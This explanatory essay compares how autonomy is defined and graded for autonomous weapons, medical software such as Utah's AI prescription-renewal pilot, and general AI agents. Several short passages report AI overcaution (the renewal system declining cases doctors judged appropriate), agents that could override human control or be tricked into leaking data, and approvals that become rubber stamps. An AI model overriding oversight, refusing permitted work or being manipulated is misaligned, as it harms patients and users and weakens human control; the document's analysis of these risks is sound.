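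The case for a narrow definition of "autonomous weapon" is that a treaty has little chance if it bans weapons few governments would give up, such as the guns that protect warships from missiles. A narrow definition might at least get countries to rule out the most alarming weapons before anyone builds them. But a definition like China's covers weapons that can't be stopped and that attack indiscriminately, which no commander would want. A country can support a ban on those without giving up anything, and carry on building drones that choose their own targets.

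The broad definition makes sense because the law of war requires people who plan an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is harder if they don't know what the weapon will hit. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a machine "understands" its orders. But it puts mines, air defences and drones that hunt for targets in one class, so knowing that a weapon is in the class isn't enough to decide whether to prohibit it. The ICRC accepts this. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest by target, area, duration and the need for human supervision. That approach seems more useful because people can then argue about particular dangers rather than about whether a weapon counts as autonomous.

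### The November 2026 agreement

Governments have discussed these weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. By 2025 their draft text had moved towards the ICRC's approach, describing weapons that can select and engage a target without a human user's intervention.

After five days of talks, 128 countries agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to the conference chair, cited in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves the rules' legal status open, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat from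 a country that favours new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". The agreement doesn't yet oblige any country to change a weapon, and the drafters must still agree which weapons the rules will cover.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A definition also mattered in a contract dispute in early 2026. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to remove contract limits on using them in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

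Anthropic described fully autonomous weapons as ones that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for this, but it didn't object to partly autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't define "fully autonomous", and its "autonomous" class is wider than Anthropic's because it includes supervised weapons such as the Phalanx. The Pentagon said it didn't want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. This doesn't necessarily rule out the weapons Anthropic described, because a commander who launches a drone to search for targets is involved in one sense, even if nobody approves what it attacks.

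OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The wording it published prohibits using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It is unclear how much this excludes, because the directive requires appropriate human judgment rather than human control of each attack.

The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about who should set the limits, so better definitions wouldn't have ended their dispute. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. In his June memorandum, Trump went further and ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on.

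A language model is also more likely to help plan an attack than to steer a missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the Pentagon treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under the 2023 directive, a model could search surveillance data and propose a ranked list of targets, and the weapons that struck them would still be semi-autonomous as long as an officer selected each target from the list. The officer would be in much the same position as the recruiter in review mode, and the directive doesn't set a minimum time to spend on each target.

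## Medicine: intended use and levels of clinical autonomy

Medical regulators classify software mainly by the purpose its maker declares, as the EU's AI Act does. Surgeons, billing experts and researchers have added scales for how much a system does without a clinician. A product can therefore have a risk category, a billing class and an autonomy level, and a high rating on one doesn't imply a high rating on the others.

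### The regulators' grid

The best-known classification by purpose is *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The scheme covers software that does a medical job by itself, rather than software that runs a machine such as a pump.

The maker's description of the software settles two things. One is how serious the patient's situation is. A situation is critical if a quick and accurate diagnosis or treatment is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. The other is how much weight the output carries. Software may *inform* care by adding to what a clinician already knows, *drive* care by guiding the next test or treatment, or *treat or diagnose* by giving an answer that people act on at once or soon afterwards. Together these give a category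 from I to IV:

| Patient's situation | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients or public health. It would include software that reads brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke, where a wrong or late answer can disable or kill the patient.

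The grid does not rate autonomy separately. Stroke software would be in Category IV whether a doctor confirmed its answer or a machine gave the drug automatically. The weight given to the output captures part of the difference, since software that only informs leaves most of the decision to the clinician. But, as under the AI Act, makers have a reason to choose the milder description, here "inform".

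The regulators called the grid a "possible" framework, so a category carries no duties until a country attaches them. A follow-up from the IMDRF (2025) lists more features for makers to consider when assessing how their software could cause harm.

### Decision support that isn't a device

In the United States, some software that advises doctors isn't legally a medical device at all, so its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. Congress created this exemption in December 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

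1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It gives recommendations or other support to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

A program that suggests a blood pressure drug could be exempt if it shows the patient's readings and the guideline behind the suggestion, but a program that finds tumours on X-rays can't be, no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its findings.

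The fourth condition makes a product's legal status depend partly on whether a human can check its output. Exempt software therefore doesn't become a device even if a doctor accepts every suggestion unread. European data protection law is stricter because it considers what the reviewer contributes. People who can check a system's output may still miss its mistakes, as the mammogram study showed.

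The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options didn't qualify. The agency now won't enforce its requirements against some software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition. According to the National Law Review, it now considers time pressure mostly under the fourth, along with how automated the software is. This is more logical, since a doctor in a hurry may be unable to check the software's reasoning. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the overall approach is the same, and that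 the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI and that the agency issued it without inviting public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The omission of AI leaves open how to treat the explanations that language models give for their recommendations. A program built on a published guideline can show its real reasons, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it arrived at its answer, so a doctor who reviews the explanation hasn't necessarily reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

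### Surgical robots

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017, numbered 0 to 5 like the SAE levels for cars. In 2024 Audrey Lee and three colleagues applied a version of the scale to surgical robots on the American market. They screened 37,981 records from FDA databases and found 49 robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023.

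| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Not counted separately |
| 1: Robot assistance | Guides or steadies a tool while the surgeon stays in continuous control | 42 |
| 2: Task autonomy | Does a set task, such as a row of stitches, once the surgeon starts it | 4 |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan and carries it out if the surgeon approves | 3 |
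| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a surgeon supervises | 0 |
| 5: Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation without a surgeon | 0 |

Lee's group started its scale at Level 1, so the 42 robots at that level probably include some that Yang's group would have placed at Level 0.

Under Baum and Laux's test, the surgeon is in the loop for choosing the plan at Level 3 and on the loop at Level 4. None of the 49 robots had reached Level 4. But a surgeon is already on the loop while a Level 2 robot stitches, because the robot continues unless she stops it. The levels therefore reflect both who chooses the plan and who carries it out.

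A robot with a high level of autonomy doesn't necessarily use much AI. The FDA recognised only two of the 49 robots as using machine learning, though more were marketed as using it. A robot's level of autonomy also didn't determine how the agency reviewed it. The agency allowed most of them onto the market because they were similar enough to an earlier device.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing clinical robots along four dimensions: what the robot can sense and do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without a person, and who holds authority. This would distinguish a robot that cuts precisely along a surgeon's plan from one that writes the plan and leaves the cutting to the surgeon.

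### The American Medical Association's billing classes

American doctors bill insurers using codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Since 2022 the AMA's code book has sorted the work that software does for clinicians into three classes:

- *Assistive* software finds relevant data without drawing conclusions, for example by marking suspicious spots on a scan.
- *Augmentative* software analyses or measures something, for example how far an artery has narrowed.
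- *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

A doctor still has to interpret and report the results of assistive and augmentative software. The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, but a doctor must act to carry them out. At level II, the software starts the diagnosis or treatment itself, but alerts the doctor and gives them a chance to override it. At level III, the software also starts the process itself, and a doctor who disagrees has to take the initiative to contest it.

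The AMA calls software "autonomous" if it reaches a conclusion on its own, even if it doesn't act on it. By Baum and Laux's test, a doctor is still in the loop at level I, and the Pentagon would call a weapon that worked this way semi-autonomous. The AMA's usage makes sense for billing, where it matters whether a doctor did the interpreting, but a hospital manager who reads "autonomous" on a product sheet can't tell whether the product acts without approval.

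### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first medical device it allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The system screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes of an adult with diabetes who hasn't previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

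The trial behind the decision produced usable results for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (90%). At those rates, if a clinic tested 1,000 people and 100 had the disease, the software would refer about 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer about 94 people without the disease, so slightly more than half the referrals would be false alarms. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, while a missed case may go another year without treatment. No doctor looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result, so the clinic's error rates are the same as the software's.

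The system answers one question by itself, but it doesn't look for other eye diseases or choose a treatment. It seems to fit level I of the AMA's autonomous class, since somebody still has to arrange the referral. Its place on the regulators' grid is less clear. It is in Category III if its answer is a diagnosis of a serious condition, but in Category II if it only guides the patient to the next examination.

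The maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. Under AMA policy since 2019, developers of autonomous medical AI should do both. The clinic remains responsible for its own mistakes, such as testing an unsuitable patient or losing a referral. This division is sensible because a family doctor who never sees the photographs can't reasonably be blamed for misreading them. But it depends on the company's promise and contracts, and another company could sell software in the same billing class without making that promise.

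### Liu and Liu's five levels

Language models that prepare prescriptions and message patients don't fit easily into scales for surgical robots or image readers. In November 2026 Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed five levels, A0 to A4, for such systems. They classify a particular task and action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels. Prescription renewals can illustrate the scale:

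| Level | Renewal example |
|---|---|
| A0: Informational support | Shows the doctor the patient's past prescriptions |
| A1: Advisory decision support | Recommends renewing one |
| A2: Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order, which a doctor must approve before it goes out |
| A3: Bounded delegated action | Sends orders by itself within set limits |
| A4: Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the treatment over time and adapts it |

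The level depends mainly on whether the system may carry out the action and whether a person has authorised it for the individual case. Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the "delegation boundary", because from A3 upwards the system acts without that authorisation. They also describe how much a system influences decisions, how long it operates and how far it can change its own scope, but they don't base the level on these.

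At A2, approval must be explicit, informed and specific to the case, which is stricter than Baum and Laux's test. A recruiter who approves all the hiring assistant's letters without opening a CV is in the loop, but her approval wouldn't qualify for A2 because it is neither informed nor specific.

Other medical schemes divide autonomy differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the step from advice to delegated execution as critical and puts it at Level 3 of its scale. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, use three levels for medical agents. A clinician reviews the output at both of the lower levels, but at the second the agent plans and does more of the work before that review. At the top level, an agent runs a whole workflow and calls a person only for exceptions. Zhu, Tian and colleagues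 judge that no current system fully reaches this level.

Liu and Liu want each system to have a written "scope of practice", like the one that limits what a nurse may do, and a safety case to justify its authority. If the conditions for safe use are not met, the hospital should withhold the action, lower the system's level or suspend the system. A1 or A2 may remain the right choice for some tasks, so they don't treat a higher level as progress. They tried the scheme on documented and hypothetical systems but acknowledge that independent researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same levels. The word "informed" is the most likely source of disagreement, because two inspectors could watch the same doctor approve an order and differ over whether she understood it.

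### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has set up a practical test of which clinical decisions can be delegated to AI. A state office can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company to learn whether they need changing, and it did so for Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. The parties signed the terms in October 2025, although the published text is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The agreement allows the system to authorise renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, but not to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

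The original list had 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state later removed two.

The system asks the patient a series of clinical questions, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. In phase 1, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In phase 2, the system may send renewals directly to the pharmacist, and the company checks 10% of cases. Phase 3 relies on random checks. The state originally planned to allow phase 2 after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to phase 2.

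Under Liu and Liu's definitions, sending a renewal is at A2 in phase 1 and A3 in phase 2. The phase 1 rating assumes that the doctor gives each case proper attention. The change between phases explains why people described the pilot differently at its launch. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI system had clinical authority "without human oversight", which was roughly what the agreement would eventually permit. The state described the pilot as it was then, with doctors approving every renewal.

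In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, which the company's doctors had supplied. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the system didn't recommend renewal, doctors agreed 69% of the time and thought it overly cautious the other 31%.

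The 97% agreement rate was measured in a way that favoured the system. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. The doctors also relied on information the system had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask something important.

Even on these figures, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor found appropriate. If the same rates held in phase 2, a random 10% check would cover about two of those 22. The other 20 patients would not necessarily come to harm, because doctors had often only wanted more information and pharmacists could still refer a case to a doctor. After about three months, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's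 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the company rated the disagreements as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. The state also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team had found that people might be able to manipulate the system.

The system's caution can also harm patients, because someone who runs out of a blood pressure drug may stop taking it. State of Utah slides describe the system's overcaution as "good", while one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could speed up renewals, but agreement rates measured before a change wouldn't show how safe the system was afterwards.

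In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The pilot continued, and the board and the AI office set up a joint working group. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its rules and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

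Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months into the pilot, which was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. The terms of a second renewal pilot specify when the system can start acting before a doctor reviews the request. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors review the first 250 requests beforehand and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. They then review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%.

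Utah has also approved a pilot in which an AI system diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it. Its first stage is also at A2 because doctors approve every prescription, but the state requires two doctors to approve each one independently because it considers starting a treatment riskier than continuing one. The A1 to A4 levels wouldn't capture that difference in risk, which is a reason to use an autonomy scale alongside a classification by purpose.

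Responsibility for a harmful renewal is less settled than the state suggests. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance that covers its AI or be able to pay claims itself. Every renewal also names a licensed doctor, whom the office describes as an accountable practitioner. But under the signed agreement, the state's licensing division won't discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This protection is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance that doctors' licensing standards are "untouched", unless a later amendment removed it. The protection does make the named doctor less likely to become a moral crumple zone. In phase 2, however, the doctor named on a prescription might never have seen the patient's case, and the licensing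 division would have promised not to discipline that doctor merely for being named.

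## AI agents: levels by user role and profiles by several dimensions

Utah's rules for Doctronic could be precise because renewing a prescription is a single, familiar action. A general-purpose AI agent may search the web, edit files, run code and email a stranger during one job. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to classify such agents. Some use a single scale, usually based on how much the user has to do, and others rate several properties separately.

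### "Levels of AGI"

In November 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", a scheme for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks). It is best known for its capability scale, which runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman". The paper also has a scale of autonomy, which starts at level 0, where a person works without AI. At levels 1 to 5, the AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent that works by itself.

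Morris and her colleagues put capability and autonomy on separate scales. They argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, although people may still prefer a lower level for a particular task.

### The user's five roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. Under this definition, autonomy is a design choice rather than a result of capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can have high autonomy if its job is simple and well defined.

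They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. They accept that software may not have real intentions and use the word loosely. In practice, agency depends largely on an agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, processing large numbers of sums that nobody checks, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for its user's opinion has higher agency and lower autonomy.

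Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability or agency, Feng and his co-authors imagine one agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level. It gets the same request each time, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. The hiring assistant can be set up in the same five ways:

| Level and user's role | The research request | The hiring assistant |
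|---|---|---|
| L1: Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | The recruiter reads the CVs and asks it to summarise a long covering letter |
| L2: Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part | They divide the CVs between them, and she edits its scores |
| L3: Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, and the user can request changes | It ranks the candidates after asking her which requirements matter most |
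| L4: Approver | The agent contacts the user only for login details, obstacles it can't overcome or approval of important actions | It ranks the candidates by itself and waits for her to approve the letters |
| L5: Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its log or switch it off | It ranks the candidates and sends the letters |

Review mode is therefore L4 and direct mode is L5. Delay mode falls between them because letters go out without approval, but the recruiter can still stop a particular letter, which an L5 observer can't do. The ten-level scale from 1978 and the OECD's form both include a veto with a time limit.

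Review mode also ranks very differently under the two schemes. On the OECD's form it counts as low autonomy, because the assistant can't act until someone agrees. The user-role scheme puts it at L4, the second-highest level, because the recruiter has no part in the work until the end. The OECD's label may reassure a manager who wants to know whether a letter can go out by accident, but the L4 label makes it clearer that the recruiter will know little about the candidates when she gives her approval.

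Feng and colleagues think L4 suits jobs with many low-stakes decisions and L1 suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Rejecting a job applicant isn't low-stakes for the applicant, so by their guidance the company should probably involve the recruiter earlier. Feng and colleagues also list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at L4.

None of the levels guarantees that a human is involved. Feng et al. count another AI agent as a user if it makes the original request. If a second agent ran the company's recruitment and approved the assistant's letters, the assistant would still be at L4, even with no person involved.

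### Autonomy certificates

Feng and his co-authors propose that an independent body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit group or a company, should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. Each certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

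Certificates could help people who combine agents from different developers. If all the agents are at L1, each will wait for somebody to give it a task. If they are all at L5, they may communicate so little that the system is hard to steer or debug.

Certificates might also improve companies' safety tests, which often check whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself, while another asks for approval first. The second agent would fail the test and so seem safer, but if it needs only one click, it is about as risky as the first.

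To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and gives the agent a set of tasks with no help. If it passes, it is at L5. If it fails, the tester tries again with the kind of help that an L4 user gives, such as approving or rejecting actions, then adds L3 help, and so on until the agent passes. If *p(k)* is the agent's score with the help typical of level *k*, and *T* is the pass mark, the result is

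level = the highest *k* for which *p(k)* ≥ *T*

An agent's level can depend on the pass mark, even when its design stays the same. Suppose an agent scores 75% alone, 85% with approvals, and 95% with both approvals and advice. It is at L5 if the pass mark is 70%, L4 if the pass mark is 80%, and L3 if the pass mark is 90%. A better underlying model could also raise the agent's level without changing when it stops to ask the user for input.

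The test therefore seems to measure capability again, which Feng and his co-authors wanted to avoid. It does detect some design choices. The hiring assistant in review mode would get stuck in the first round because nobody would approve its letters, and it would correctly be rated L4. But an assistant in direct mode would also fail the first round if it ranked candidates badly. If the tester's advice then improved its rankings enough to pass, it would get a lower level, even though it normally sends every letter without asking anyone.

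Feng and his co-authors also describe the aim as measuring how much involvement an agent *requests*, which is closer to their definition. The tester could measure this from its logs. A certifier would still need a different test to establish that an agent never exceeds its level. For the hiring assistant in review mode, the certifier could leave the approval requests unanswered for a week, tell the assistant that the vacancy is urgent, and see whether it sends any letters.

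### Profiles on four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. They released the scheme as a preprint in April 2025 and published it in *Nature* in August 2026. The grades below come from the preprint.

Their autonomy scale adapts the SAE levels for cars. At the low end of goal complexity, a system pursues one simple goal directly. Systems further up break a goal into parts and balance them, and those at the top generate new goals and interpret vague instructions. Generality ranges from a single task, such as one game, to everything the human mind can do. Goal complexity and generality often rise together, but they don't have to. A system that managed the world's air traffic would have very complex goals in a single field, while a household assistant might do many unrelated but simple jobs.

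Efficacy, the ability to affect the surroundings, depends on how much control the agent has and on where it operates. An agent may have constrained, intermediate or comprehensive control. Its environment may be simulated, mediated (so that a person has to turn its output into an effect on the world) or physical. The grades follow a simple sum, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present them as a table:

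efficacy = control (1, 2 or 3) + environment (0, 1 or 2)

An agent that can only observe gets 0. An agent with complete control of a simulation gets 3 (3 + 0), as does a robot with few available actions in the physical world (1 + 2). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these grades a rule of thumb and expect the weights to need adjusting.

The environments leave out a common case, in which an agent acts directly through software. An agent that pays a supplier through a bank's software doesn't handle any physical objects, but it also doesn't need a person to carry out the payment. The same is true of the hiring assistant in direct mode when it emails a rejection.

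Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude rank equally on autonomy, and both rank above ChatGPT. But AlphaGo can only affect a game of Go, whereas Claude with tools can operate a computer. As with the four stages of automation, one system clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, Claude outranks AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and the Waymo car outranks AlphaGo. The other three of the six pairs have no clear order. The Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality, so a regulator would have no basis for calling either one more of an agent.

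Each dimension also suggests a different safeguard. Highly autonomous agents need continuous monitoring and a way to override them, since mistakes can build up quickly. *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on the *Nature* article, gives the example of an agent running a power grid that misreads a voltage change and reroutes the supply several times before its supervisor has understood the first alert. Agents with high efficacy need a careful assessment of possible harm. Complex goals make it harder to check that an agent is doing what people intended, and may require tools for examining its internal reasoning. Rules for a single industry won't cover all the effects of a highly general agent.

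Adding tools, memory or millions of users can change an agent's profile. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's comparison of ChatGPT-3.5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the models also differ. A fairer test would grade the same model with and without tools.

Other people might give different grades. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy because people start and end its games and handle technical problems. But it chooses every move itself, and level 4 covers systems that can do everything alone in certain circumstances, so someone else could reasonably give it a 4. According to 凤凰网科技, the framework still has no working measures, and it is not settled who should set the grades.

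Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest some possible measures. One for control is "empowerment", an idea from information theory. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will sense afterwards:

empowerment = max *I*(action; later observation)

where *I* is mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the agent can reliably bring about *n* distinguishable results, its empowerment is log₂ *n* bits. This measures the range of an agent's choices but not their importance. Deciding whether to send a rejection letter has two possible results and so gives one bit, but so does deciding whether to launch a missile. The scheme has only its three types of environment to tell such cases apart.

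Researchers also choose different dimensions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use five: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency over time). They leave out generality, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate dimension for learning or consistency. Learning would matter a great deal for the hiring assistant if the vendor let it adjust its scores after each hire, because its rankings could be fair in March but unfair by December.

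### What an agent may do and what it can undo

Feng and his co-authors explain that developers can choose a level, but give little guidance on which one to choose. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a procedure for this at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 (recognising patterns) to C5 (running a whole operation). They then choose what it may do:

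- A1: It performs a small task when a person calls on it.
- A2: It gives advice, and people carry it out.
- A3: It carries out a series of steps under supervision.
- A4: It pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- A5: It runs operations under policies that people set in advance.

The capability rating sets the upper limit, so a C4 agent can't go above A4. If the risk is unacceptable at that level, the reviewers try the next one down. If it is still unacceptable at A1, the company shouldn't deploy the agent without redesigning it.

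Zheng and his co-authors report two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below their limits. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan the whole repair, which makes it C4, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, only giving advice, because a mistake about equipment could endanger people and might be irreversible.

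These cases show that a large company can separate permission from capability in practice. Zheng and colleagues give no accident or error rates, so the cases don't show whether this separation has prevented any harm. They also have not yet studied how much reviewers' ratings vary.

The upper limit seems wrong for simple machines. Under the company's table, a C1 system can't go above A1, so it may act only when someone calls on it. But the Phalanx gun has long fired by itself, and Feng's calculator agent runs all day unsupervised. The relevant capability is doing a particular job reliably, and a very limited system may do a narrow job well.

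Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a scale for agency. They keep Feng's five user roles for autonomy and rank agency by what the agent's tools can reach:

1. It works only with the material in front of it.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks forms for missing fields.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
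5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

In their account, reversibility is a property of the action, whoever approves it. A rejection letter is just as hard to take back if the recruiter read every CV before approving it. The hiring assistant is therefore at the highest level of agency in both review and direct mode. In delay mode, each letter is easy to stop for 24 hours and hard to undo after that, so the delay protects applicants only if someone looks at the letters within that time.

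Safin and Balta agree that autonomy and agency are separate ideas but argue that designers can't set them independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its actions should be less consequential. An agent that reads new laws all day and writes summaries can run with little supervision, whereas an agent that files official documents should usually wait for a person. This advice is sensible, but they describe the trade-off only roughly and don't measure it.

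They also changed Feng's L5. Their L5 observer "can intervene", while Feng's can only switch the agent off. Delay mode therefore fits their L5 but falls between two of Feng's levels. The labels are also confusing because ExxonMobil's A3 is unrelated to the A3 that Liu and Liu use for medical software.

| | Review mode | Delay mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | L4, approver | Between L4 and L5 | L5, observer |
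| Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Permission (Zheng and colleagues) | A3 | A3 or A4 | A4 |
| Agency (Safin and Balta) | 5 | 4 for a day, then 5 | 5 |

All these scales rate one agent, or one system of agents, at a time. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that a single ladder can't describe someone who runs many agents at once, and mentions that some programmers may already be running hundreds or thousands. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters for oversight. If each of *N* agents asks for approval *r* times an hour, and a proper check takes *m* minutes, one person can keep up only if

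*N* × *r* × *m* ≤ 60

If each agent makes six requests an hour and each check takes one minute, one person can oversee at most ten agents. With 20 agents, each hour of work would need two hours of checking. Each agent would still be at L4, and its certificate would still be accurate, but the approvals would mean very little. Osmani describes using a manager agent to check the others and pass on only the decisions that a human must make. This saves the person time but lets the manager agent decide what that person sees.

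### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that people should never build agents at the top of the scale. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Such an agent might override human control, and its mistakes and weaknesses could lead to further harm. For instance, a criminal who tricks an agent into revealing confidential information can use that information to damage the user's finances or reputation and to find more victims. Mitchell and her colleagues think semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

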